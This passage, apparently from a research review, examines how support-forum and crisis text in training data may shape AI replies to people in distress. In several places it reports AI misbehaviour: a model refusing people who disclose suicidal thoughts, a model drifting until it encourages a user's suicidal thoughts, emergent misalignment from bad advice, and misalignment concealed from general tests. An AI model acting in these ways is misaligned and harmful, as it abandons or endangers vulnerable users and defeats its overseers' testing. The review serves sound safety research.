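Nobody appears to have tested this directly by pretraining models on corpora that differ only in their crisis conversation and comparing the models' replies to disclosures of distress. The closest experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, specialized dataset.

Chu and colleagues made six versions of Meta's Llama 3, one for each of six Twitter communities that discussed diet and body image. They trained each version on up to 10,000 of its community's tweets, plus 52,000 general instructions with answers so that it could still follow instructions. Each tweet served as the answer to a request such as "What would you tweet?" They then asked each version questions from an eating-disorder screening questionnaire, generated 50 answers to each, and took the majority answer.

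| Community whose tweets the model learned from | Score on the concern scale | Other warning signs, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 45.0 | 3 |
| Keto and other diets | 33.3 | 3 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 | 1 |
| Body image | 15.0 | 0 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | 1 |
| Critical of eating-disorder communities | 13.3 | 0 |

The order is roughly what one would expect from the communities, and the six versions differed only in the tweets they learned from. They also generalized beyond those tweets. Most of the 27 test topics hardly appeared in the training text, because the researchers had removed hashtags. A specialist compared 300 pairs of generated tweets, each with one from the tuned model and one from an ordinary Llama 3 that had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. The specialist still judged the tuned model's tweet more typical of the community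 in 248 pairs.

The critics' tweets were the most toxic, but the model trained on them tied for the lowest concern score, so hostile language was again a poor predictor of harm.

However, Chu and colleagues kept only original posts and discarded comments, so their models learned how members talk about themselves and their bodies but had little chance to learn how members answer someone who is struggling. The main results also include no score for an untuned Llama 3, so they show how the six versions differ from one another but not how much tuning changed each one.

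Imitation on request also differs from a default reply. When someone asks a model what a member of a community would tweet, they have already specified the speaker. This fixes the first factor in the formula and tests only the second, how well the model can imitate that speaker. A model can do this very well and still never talk that way to a user who says they feel hopeless.

In *From Reddit to Generative AI*, Kursuncu, Padhi and colleagues (2025) took 21,000 posts from r/Anxiety, a Reddit forum for people with anxiety, and used them, paired with replies, to tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Each post had a comment from another user that scored above four net votes. Evaluators with clinical experience then rated 350 replies from each model with tuning and 350 from each without it.

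| Share of replies rated as | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 94.1% | 70.4% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Sympathetic | 42.7% | 10.1% | 25.6% | 11.4% |
| Practical and relevant | 85.7% | 52.2% | 92.3% | 68.6% |
| Free of toxic language | 100% | 95.9% | 100% | 98.1% |

The evaluators also found harm-related content in about 10 of the tuned GPT-3.5's 350 replies (2.8%) and in none of the other three models' replies.

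Tuning on replies from people who were trying to help made both models less supportive. This fits the idea that the models picked up the forum's style, since peer replies often contain little explicit empathy. GPT-3.5's language also dropped from an eighth-grade to a sixth-grade reading level, and automatic scores for insults and profanity rose but stayed low.

Another explanation is that tuning damaged the models. Both had already been through post-training, and further training on almost any informal text might weaken an assistant's manner. Kursuncu and colleagues suggest that tuning undid some of the safety training. They had no comparison model tuned on replies about another topic, such as gardening, and their evaluators did not rate the original human replies. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models picked up r/Anxiety's norms or only lost some of their post-training. An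 automatic measure of similarity to the human replies might have helped, but the paper reports it inconsistently. According to the text, tuning improved GPT-3.5's score, but the untuned model ranks higher in the table.

The two main evaluators agreed on about 70% of replies for empathy and 72% for sympathy, but on only 49.7% for whether a reply was practical and relevant, which is no better than chance. A third evaluator broke the ties. The fall in sympathy is probably too large for this disagreement to explain, but the figures for practicality deserve little weight.

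Questions earned fewer likes on TalkLife, so selecting posts by votes could also have taught the models to ask fewer of them, but the evidence is mixed. An automatic score for asking about the person's situation fell by 15% for GPT-3.5 and rose by 45% for Llama 2, which had asked very little to begin with.

A third experiment comes closer to isolating a single norm. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) tuned the same two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, on each of two sets of 1,047 peer replies from Sharma and colleagues' labelled data. Every reply in one set expressed some emotional reaction to the post, and no reply in the other did. The researchers then had the models answer Reddit posts and used a classifier to detect replies that minimized the person's trouble with generic advice or reassurance.

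The models tuned on emotional replies minimized more. Mistral did so in 62.1% of its replies to people seeking advice, and Llama in 53.4% of its replies to people writing about grief or stress. When the models were tuned on unemotional replies, the classifier found no misplaced positivity of any kind in 58.4% and 54.2% of replies in the same two settings.

Warmer examples probably produced more dismissive replies because of how the examples were labeled. Almajed and ALdayel combined weak and strong emotional reactions, and by Sharma and colleagues' counts about six in seven emotional reactions are weak ones, such as "Everything will be fine." A model that learns from hundreds of replies like that will learn to reassure people before finding out what is wrong. If this explanation is right, the norm did pass to the models, but it was not the norm that the label "strong emotion" suggests.

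The classifier's performance was mediocre, with a macro-F1 of 0.52, and human annotators had agreed at best moderately about replies to people in serious distress. Comparing models tuned on the two training sets is still useful, because any damage from tuning in general would affect both.

All these models are old or small by current standards. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. Current assistants have had much more post-training, so training on the same forum replies might change them less, or it might do more damage by undoing more of what they learned in post-training.

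### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning is a poor stand-in for pretraining for several reasons, most obviously because community text makes up a much larger share of the tuning data. Forum replies made up all of Kursuncu and colleagues' tuning data, and tweets made up about 16% of Chu and colleagues', whereas the middle estimate for mental-health conversation in Dolma was 0.17%.

The order of training is also reversed. These researchers added community text after post-training, so nothing came later to correct its effect.

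Fine-tuning also trains the assistant itself to write like the community. Kursuncu and colleagues trained the models to produce a forum member's comment as their own answer to a user. During pretraining, a similar comment appears on a web page, perhaps below a username and a date, and the model learns that a forum member writes this way on a forum. The tuning experiments don't test whether learning this in pretraining makes the assistant write this way too.

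These differences suggest that fine-tuning exaggerates the influence of forum text, but early training can also have effects that late training lacks. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections about values into pretraining documents. Models made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the reflections appeared throughout pretraining, but not when they appeared only in the last stage. However, the late reflections worked at least as well for resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

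Forum norms could behave like either of these, so a fine-tuning result doesn't give a reliable upper or lower limit. The models in that study had at most 3 billion parameters, and the reflections stated values explicitly, which forum replies seldom do.

Some evidence suggests that a model's capacity to play different characters comes from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a study of the internal patterns that correspond to character traits, reports that these patterns form early in pretraining. It also found that adding a pattern from an early version of a model still changes the behaviour of the finished assistant.

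Something similar seems true of recognizing emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion can be read as accurately from the internal activity of base models as from that of instruction-trained models. Both results support the view that post-training works with material already in the model. Neither identifies which training text that material came from, so it could have come from novels as easily as from support forums.

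### Which characters influence the assistant?

An assistant can take on the traits of human characters in the stories it is trained on. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on thousands of short synthetic stories, then holding ordinary conversations with the models.

One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helpful character started to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A conversational norm also links a kind of message to a kind of reply. The result shows that a model can learn such a link from a few examples and act on it only when that kind of message arrives, so a test without such messages would miss it.

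Another experiment used stories about helpers who always gave good help, both with spreadsheets and with troubles such as grief or job loss. The narration hinted through posture and gesture at which kind of work they enjoyed. The researchers then asked Kimi to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 43% of the time after neutral stories, 66% after stories whose helpers seemed to dislike giving support, and 16% after stories whose helpers seemed to like it. If forum text works the same way, supporters who sound weary could affect a model even when their advice is good.

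The researchers gave two types of character different harmless quirks, such as bringing up bees or crows when told not to do something, and checked which quirk the assistant picked up. It adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The gap was much smaller between polite characters who gave help (about 30%) and polite characters who asked for it (about 20%).

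In a support thread, therefore, the people who answer kindly may influence an assistant most, but the person in distress may influence it too. Warmth could also give some harmful speakers influence out of proportion to their numbers. A member of a pro-eating-disorder group who affectionately encourages a dangerous diet resembles a helpful assistant more closely than a critic who swears at the group. Nobody has tested this with real community text. In most of the experiments, the assistant wrote the stories itself during training, though the researchers largely reproduced the effect of resemblance in a base model trained on the stories as plain documents.

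The assistant may resemble professionals more than peers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside three open-weight models for patterns that separate the default assistant from 275 other roles. The main pattern, the Assistant Axis, runs from characters such as ghosts, bards and hermits to consultants and reviewers, with the assistant near the consultants. When they pushed two base models towards the assistant's end, the models' completions of "My job is to" increasingly described supportive and professional roles, including therapists.

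In the invented example, post-training may shift the weights from peers towards professionals, which would help because the professionals ask about safety far more often. But the first factor in the formula depends on the message, and disclosures seem to shift the weights towards peers. When Lu and colleagues simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant's end of the axis during coding and writing tasks and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations. A reply's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and messages that revealed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved it furthest.

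Harmful answers were more common far from the assistant's end of the axis, although many of the characters there are harmless. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted away from that end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's internal activity within its normal range on the axis prevented this.

The experiment shows that a model can stop answering as its usual assistant when someone is in distress, but not that it starts answering like a forum member. The characters at the far end of the axis are theatrical and mystical, and a model could have learned that dramatic voice from fiction rather than from forums.

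### When harmful advice spreads beyond its subject

Training on harmful replies can change a model's behaviour even in situations unrelated to those in the training data, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated emergent misalignment using bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each subject, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 other prompts, some from vulnerable users.

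Copies of a model trained on wrong answers gave malicious or unethical replies on many subjects. Copies trained on correct answers did not, so further training alone was not the cause. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports the same contrast in other work. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than cartoonish errors such as telling people never to see a doctor. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model tuned on bad medical advice was given prompts from outside its training subject, and 26.8% of its answers were misaligned (360 of 1,344).

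Marks and colleagues explain the effect by the kind of character the answers imply. Someone who answers medical questions wrongly may be malicious or sarcastic, so training on those answers makes malicious and sarcastic characters more probable in all contexts. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this account inside GPT-4o. The internal pattern that most strongly controlled the effect also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

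A reply that praises someone for starving, or tells them that doctors never understand, is bad medical advice to a vulnerable person. If emergent misalignment applies to such replies, a model that learns from them could become more harmful well beyond conversations about food. Chu and colleagues didn't test for this, so it remains an inference.

Real community text may have a weaker effect than the synthetic advice Wang and colleagues used for their main results. When they tuned models on human-written data, they found broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Forum advice also mixes good and bad, and much of the bad advice is clumsy but sincere, so it gives a reader or a model weaker evidence of malice.

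Mixing harmful data with ordinary data also weakens its effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tuned six models on data that was half harmful advice and half ordinary chat, and only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 200 good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Post-training supplies far more good examples than that.

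But dilution may hide the effect without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes work in which mixing in other data, or adding harmless training afterwards, hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the harmful training data. If a model had learned from a harmful community, the misalignment might appear only in its replies to distressed people, and a developer who tested it on requests for weapons or fraud could conclude that it was safe.

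Pretraining offers no obvious protection against later tuning on bad advice in a narrow domain. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how pretraining text portrays AI and reports that all four of its models became misaligned after such tuning.

A model can also give vulnerable people harmful replies without any training on harmful advice about distress. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request and had given no safety training. Before any tuning on bad advice, it gave misaligned answers in 7% of cases, and some of these suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. Nobody has traced where the model learned to give such answers.

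Even data that looks harmless can have such an effect. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used an automated search to find sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that changed a small model unexpectedly. They searched for eight behaviours, including encouraging self-harm, and collected 6,575 datasets. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets could name a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

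The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Because the researchers searched for these datasets on purpose, the results are little evidence of how often a developer would produce one by accident. But they make it harder to infer from a chatbot's reply which training data produced it. If a model encourages self-harm, it may have learned to do so from a harmful community, or from training examples that never mention distress.

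## Which features of current replies come from forum text and which from later training?

A chatbot that tells someone in distress "you're not alone" may have learned the phrase from a support forum, a charity's website, or examples that its developer wrote for post-training. Comparing chatbot replies with forum replies can help narrow down the source. If a habit is common in chatbots but rare among forum members, it probably came from somewhere else, such as clinical web pages or later training, although post-training can also take the manner of a few forum members and make it the model's usual one. Habits that chatbots and forum members share could have come from the forums or from another source.

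### How default replies differ from peer replies

In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B (all now old models) 24,114 posts from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. The models received no system prompt or other instructions, so their answers were default replies. The researchers compared these with 138,758 replies from forum members. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo, and the other two models differed from forum members in much the same ways.

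| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo compared with peers |
|---|---|
| "I", "me" and similar words | 70% lower |
| "We", "us" and similar words | 71% lower |
| "You" and similar words | 39% higher |
| Words about the past | 62% lower |
| Words about health | 207% higher |
| Angry words | 90% lower |
| Formality | 30% higher |
| Empathy, as a classifier scored it | 19% higher |
| Variety from one reply to the next | 57% lower |

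Forum replies and model replies differ most clearly in their use of the first person. Forum members tell stories about themselves, and a model that copied them would write "I" far more often than these models did. Post-training is the most likely reason for the difference. When a post asked for other people's experiences, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes answered that, as an AI, it had none. No forum member writes that about themselves, so this is one of the features that can most safely be attributed to later training, although a newer base model could also have picked up the phrase from chatbot output on the web.

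The formality of current models' replies probably doesn't come from forums. When Shimgekar and colleagues had GPT-4o answer posts from r/SuicideWatch, its default replies averaged 235 words, against 55 for the forum's members, and scored 0.95 for formality, against 0.57. The formality could come from post-training or from formal pretraining text such as clinical articles and encyclopaedias, but nobody has checked how formally the base versions of these models answer.

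The lack of variety in the model's replies is weaker evidence than it seems, because one model wrote them all, while thousands of people wrote the forum replies. A single volunteer who answered 24,114 posts would also repeat themselves.

The two studies have different results on empathy. GPT-4o's default replies to r/SuicideWatch posts scored slightly lower than peer replies (0.65 versus 0.70). The gap closed when the prompt described the themes of the post and the features of supportive replies. If a few lines of prompt can erase the difference, it is weak evidence about where a model's warmth came from.

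A clinical psychologist on Saha and colleagues' team judged the models' replies to be less warm than the classifier did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the psychologist gave a sample of 100 AI replies an average of 5.00 for factual accuracy, but 1.82 for emotional attunement and 2.64 for responding to the person's circumstances. The psychologist didn't rate any peer replies, which might have scored just as badly.

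The lack of questions in model replies is harder to attribute. In a sample of 50 posts, Saha and colleagues noticed that forum members asked for clarification and the models didn't. But questions are also uncommon on Reddit, appearing in 16% of the replies that Sharma and colleagues labelled. A model could have learned to answer without asking questions either from the forums or from post-training examples in which a single complete answer earns the best score.

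The models also gave many posters the same advice, to see a professional or join a support group. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines when models make such referrals, using 840 handwritten prompts about 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity. The eight models recommended human help much more often for mild symptoms than for no symptoms. As symptoms became more severe, only some models changed their behaviour. The models probably learned from much of the same web text, so these differences suggest that later training sets the threshold, though differences in how developers filter their text could also contribute.

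### Claims to have been through the same thing

Models rarely claim personal experience by default, but they can when asked to sound like a peer. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, call such claims synthetic lived experience. They instructed three models to respond as peer supporters to posts from two online communities. The posts were by people caring for a relative with dementia, so they are about guilt, exhaustion and grief more than suicide.

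Even then, the models used the first person much less than people did. "I" and similar words made up 4.2% of the words in human replies, 1.7% in replies from Llama 3.1, 0.9% in those from MedGemma (a medical model from Google) and 0.2% in those from GPT-4o mini. Llama sometimes wrote that it had been in similar situations, GPT-4o mini wrote that many caregivers share these feelings, and MedGemma reflected the feeling back with phrases such as "it sounds like". All three models had the same instructions, so the differences must come from the models themselves, but the study can't show which stage of training produced them.

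The researchers also read 1,000 human replies and sorted the stories in them into seven types:

- finding a way through doctors, care homes and insurance (26% of replies);
- grief and getting through it (19%);
- advice drawn from what the writer had tried (18%);
- having been in a similar situation (16%);
- admitting to the same guilt or anger, to ease the other person's shame (7%);
- learning to set limits (6%);
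- warnings about mistakes (5%).

The models reproduced the comfort in these stories much better than the content. A human might explain which questions mattered when choosing a care home, whereas Llama suggested contacting a social worker. Models seem to pick up the form of a peer reply more easily than the experience and details that make it useful. A model would have to invent those details, which would mislead the caregiver more than a vague "I've been there".

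The wording of these replies very likely comes from text that people wrote about their own lives. Support forums are an obvious source, but memoirs, blogs and advice columns contain the same phrases. How readily a model uses those phrases seems to depend on later training.

### Agreeing with the person

Peers often take a poster's side, and so do chatbots. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate taking someone's side from comforting them. They collected 178,858 Reddit posts by 14,040 people who had posted in both venting and advice communities. They selected 2,991 of these posts, about half venting and half advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each one once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

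Two other models then scored the replies for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation), and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of what happened or who is to blame). The table shows how each role changed the scores compared with the default reply, in standard deviations.

| Role in the prompt | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
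| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The changes are modest, but a two-sentence prompt produced them without retraining the model. They fit the idea that a model can imitate many kinds of speaker and that the context affects which one it imitates. A user who treats a chatbot as a friend may get more of the agreement that friends offer, whatever default its developer intended.

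The model also endorsed more when people were venting than when they wanted advice, by 0.31 standard deviations. The gap was still 0.23 after the researchers adjusted for the posts' length, mood and subject. GPT-5.6 may have learned from forums that people who vent want someone on their side. But Chi and colleagues didn't score the replies people had posted under these messages, so there is no way to tell whether the model was following the communities' norm or responding to angrier posts.

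Post-training could easily leave this habit in place. The researchers asked 94 American adults to judge a sample of the replies. Of the 30 cases where two clinically trained raters both saw endorsement, most of the lay raters noticed it in only 18 (60%). The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. Raters who don't notice endorsement can't mark it down, so reward training on ratings like these would do little to reduce it. The trained raters didn't agree very well about endorsement either (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it is hard to train against.

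### Ordinary diet talk

For eating disorders, the harmful influence may come from text that filters for pro-self-harm communities would miss. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) sent 11,712 constructed prompts to three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Some prompts mentioned an eating disorder, gave a misleading reason for asking, or made a restrictive request. Others were ordinary food questions with no sign of risk.

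Even answers to ordinary questions often used the language of dieting, in which food is something to restrict and some foods are virtuous. A clinician who specializes in eating disorders reviewed 268 replies. Among those that gave advice on ordinary questions with no sign of risk, the clinician judged 32% of Gemma's, 30% of Llama's and 4% of Qwen's unsafe. A reader without an eating disorder might see nothing wrong with the unsafe replies.

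The researchers suggest that models learn this language from web text that presents restriction and weight loss as normal health advice. This is plausible because such advice appears in magazines, fitness blogs and health pages, and a quality filter that favours health pages might increase its share. But the study didn't test this by changing the training text or examining a base model, and reward training could produce the same advice if raters thought it sounded responsible.

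The counts of diet language are hard to interpret because the word lists include common foods and cooking methods, which almost any answer about what to eat will mention. The clinician's ratings are better evidence, but they come from a single coauthor, who rated about 23 replies per model in each condition. The automatic count of refusals also looks unreliable for Qwen. It classified 46% of replies as complete refusals in one condition with a risky context and 70% in the other, but the clinician's sample from those conditions contained none.

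Gemma refuses more consistently. It refused completely 94% of the time when the context signalled risk but the question was ordinary. The clinician rated every complete refusal in the sample as safe. That makes sense for diet advice, which might do harm, but refusing to respond to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts only withholds support.

### Refusing a disclosure, or missing it

The most detailed study of replies to disclosures is by Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*. They tested eight models on 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 posts from a dataset for detecting self-harm, and 243 posts from X that annotators had labelled as self-harm. Each model answered every post under four conditions:

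- a baseline prompt that asked for a kind, clear and helpful reply;
- the same post with labels describing the signs of suicide risk or self-harm in it;
- the post with a protocol that clinicians on the team had helped to write;
- the post with both the labels and the protocol.

Since the baseline prompt asked for empathy, these aren't quite default replies. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, judged each reply twice. First it decided whether the reply engaged with what the person had written. A refusal here includes a bare referral or sympathy so general that it would fit any post. Then it answered 29 yes-or-no questions about risks in the reply, such as overlooked distress, false information, agreement with harmful beliefs and overconfident claims. One "yes" was enough to flag a reply. These are the results for the r/SuicideWatch posts:

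| Model | Refused at baseline | Flagged at baseline | Flagged with labels | Flagged with protocol | Flagged with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
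| GPT-4o mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

Only two of the models had a serious problem with refusal. The usual fault was inattention, where the model replied but missed or mishandled signs of danger or distress. The judge flagged fewer baseline replies on the other two datasets, from 13.4% to 45.8% on one and from 14.8% to 24.3% on the other.

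Labels telling the models that a post showed signs of suicide risk significantly raised the share of flagged replies in four of the eight models (Llama, Gemma, Phi and GPT-4o mini), even though Llama now refused only 1.2% of the posts. In all four, the rise came from inattention, which the labels might have been expected to reduce. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because it also told the models not to mention the labels. A model that obeyed by avoiding the subject of suicide would look inattentive to the judge.

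The labels had mixed effects on the other datasets. They helped several models, but they raised the share of Gemma's replies to posts on X that contained inaccurate information, including unsuitable sources of help, from 13.6% to 63.2%.

The protocol worked far better. It describes three levels of concern and what to do at each. At the highest level, the model should say plainly that it is worried about the person's safety, acknowledge their distress, give emergency and helpline contacts, encourage them to reach someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe now. The protocol alone significantly reduced flagged replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and in all 24 when combined with the labels.

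Both exceptions involved posts on X. The share of Gemini's replies to those posts that were flagged barely changed with the protocol alone (16.9% to 16.5%) but fell to 2.1% once the labels were added. With only the protocol, the model had to choose the level of concern itself, and it may have chosen too low a level for some posts.

The protocol succeeded partly because it asks for several of the things the judge looks for, and because a short reply with no general advice has fewer chances to include a mistake. It also tells the model what a good reply contains, so the result doesn't show that the models had already learned this from their training text. It shows only that their training didn't prevent them from following good instructions.

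### Does refusal training spill over to disclosures?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training may also make the models refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts. To test this, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, after removing every request about suicide or self-harm. They used the average difference as a pattern associated with refusal in general, then checked whether it was stronger for the disclosures that a model refused than for those it answered.

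In the two models that refused often, Llama and Phi, the general refusal pattern predicted explicit refusals. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its scores across the datasets were 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama and 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi. Weakening the pattern made both models refuse far fewer disclosures, so it helps cause these refusals. But weakening it also increased the share of flagged replies in five of six comparisons, so a model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily answer well.

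The habit of formally declining to help people in distress most likely comes from later training. Forum members who can't help usually just don't reply, so forum text contains few examples of such refusals. Still, the researchers didn't examine base models, and the other models refused too rarely for a reliable test.

The same paper contains the only direct hint of forum style inside a model. The researchers traced which internal features influenced the wording of seven replies from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Features for forum formatting, first-person disclosure and apology kept appearing, while those for depression and safety had only weak or indirect links to the wording. The replies read like general forum sympathy. But the researchers had chosen these replies because they were inattentive, and a language model had named the features. The disclosures the model was answering also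 probably came from online communities, so the features may have been responding to the prompt. The researchers call the analysis descriptive, and two other small models showed different patterns.

### Comparing an assistant with its own base model

All the comparisons above start from finished assistants. A better way to separate the stages is to give a base model and its post-trained version the same opening words of a reply and see how each continues. Without those opening words, the base model might not write a reply at all.

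In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used this design to investigate why Google's Gemma models express extreme frustration and self-criticism when users keep rejecting their answers. They took 20 of Gemma's most frustrated replies and cut each one off just before the first emotional words. They also cut the replies to number puzzles near the start, while the tone was still neutral. The later cut tests whether a model continues an emotional reply, and the earlier cut tests whether it becomes emotional unprompted. Another model paraphrased the openings to make them sound less like Gemma.

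The base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo then continued each opening 50 times, and a judge scored the frustration in each continuation from 0 to 10. The three base models had broadly similar scores. Post-training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. From neutral openings, 6% of the post-trained Gemma's continuations scored 5 or more, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo. If the researchers had tested only the post-trained models, they could have attributed Gemma's higher scores to its pretraining text.

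This experiment measured the distress that models express about their own failures, not how well they care for a user. But a researcher could apply the same design to users' disclosures of distress. After a message such as "I can't see the point of anything lately", the researcher would start every model version's reply with the same words, such as "That sounds really hard", and count what came next. To isolate the effect of forum text, the researcher would also need a base model trained without it. The figures below are invented.

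| What the continuation contains | Base model, no forum text | Base model, with forum text | Assistant trained from the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal story | 15% | 40% | 1% |
| A referral to a professional | 12% | 10% | 70% |

In this example, forum text adds 25 percentage points to the rate of personal stories, and post-training removes nearly all of them. Referrals come almost entirely from post-training. Without the first column, the researcher could attribute the stories to pretraining but not specifically to forums.

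A base model sounds more like a chatbot when it continues words from a chatbot's reply, and more like a forum poster when it continues words from a forum, so a fair test would use openings from peers, clinicians and assistants. Base models may also have seen chatbot conversations on the web or during midtraining, so a model that offers a referral hasn't necessarily learned to do so from human conversations.

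### Likely sources, feature by feature

Nobody has yet run this test on replies to people in distress, so the attributions below are inferred from finished models. The last column rates the evidence for where each feature comes from, not for whether it exists.

| Feature of the reply | Likely source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is an AI and has no experiences | Later training | Fairly strong: peers don't write this, though newer web text may contain it |
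| Few personal stories by default | Later training | Moderate: peers tell many, and models produce some when asked to act as peers |
| The wording of "I've been there" | Human accounts in pretraining text, including forums | Moderate for human accounts; weak for forums in particular |
| Long, formal replies | Later training, perhaps with clinical and reference text | Moderate that forums aren't the source; weak on which other source it is |
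| Warmth and validation | Unclear | Weak: peers and models both show it, and studies disagree about which shows more |
| Few clarifying questions | Unclear | Weak: most peer replies on Reddit don't ask questions either |
| Agreement with the person's account | Forum text, reward training or both | Weak on the source; good evidence that the prompt changes it |
| Referral after mild symptoms | Later training | Weak to moderate: models differ in how they respond to severity |
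| Refusal of disclosures | General refusal training | Moderate in two small models; untested in base models |
| Inattention to signs of danger | Unclear | Weak: common at baseline, but nobody has traced it |
| Diet talk in answers about food | Ordinary web text about health and weight | Weak: plausible but untested |
| Forum formatting and apology | Forum text | Very weak: seven replies from one very small model |

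## What does filtering the training data achieve?

If a model learns some of its worst replies from harmful communities, removing their text before training could prevent those replies. The filter would have to distinguish that text from recovery stories and prevention material, which use much of the same vocabulary. Nobody appears to have filtered self-harm text out of a corpus, trained a model on the rest, and tested how it answers people in distress. The available evidence comes from tests of the filters themselves and from models trained without other kinds of material.

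### Filtering by word, page or token

A word blocklist like the one used to filter C4 takes little compute to run and is easy to inspect, but it filters text without regard to what the writer means. A blocklist that includes the word "suicide" could remove both a helpline's advice page and a post that encourages suicide.

A document classifier scores each page as a whole, and the developer removes every page that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful pages that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed pages that are harmful. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

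*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) compared the two methods by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on different versions of C4. The blocklist removed 21% of the data and cut the models' score for generating toxic text by 26%. A classifier for insults, threats and profanity cut the score almost as much, by 24%, while removing only 14% of the data.

Token-level filtering targets individual tokens within a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to label each token based on the words on both sides of it, then tried two ways of handling the unwanted tokens. Loss masking lets the model read those tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

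Token-level filtering suits threads that mix harmful and helpful replies. If one member praises a dangerous diet and another offers to keep someone company until their clinic appointment, a developer could remove the praise and keep the offer. With loss masking, the praise could stay in the text as context for a later member's objection, but the model would not be trained to produce it.

Developers may not filter for self-harm at all. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content, personal data and duplicates from the training data of a 501-billion-parameter model, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms for later models. General quality filters removed about 86% of the English web text that remained after deduplication, so they probably had much more effect than the targeted filters on which crisis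 conversations stayed in the data.

Reflection AI also tested quality classifiers on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 0.52, DCLM's 0.65 and the company's own 0.91. The set included other kinds of difficult pages too, but the scores suggest that a standard quality filter could easily discard a thoughtful page about suicide.

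### Discussing harm and promoting it

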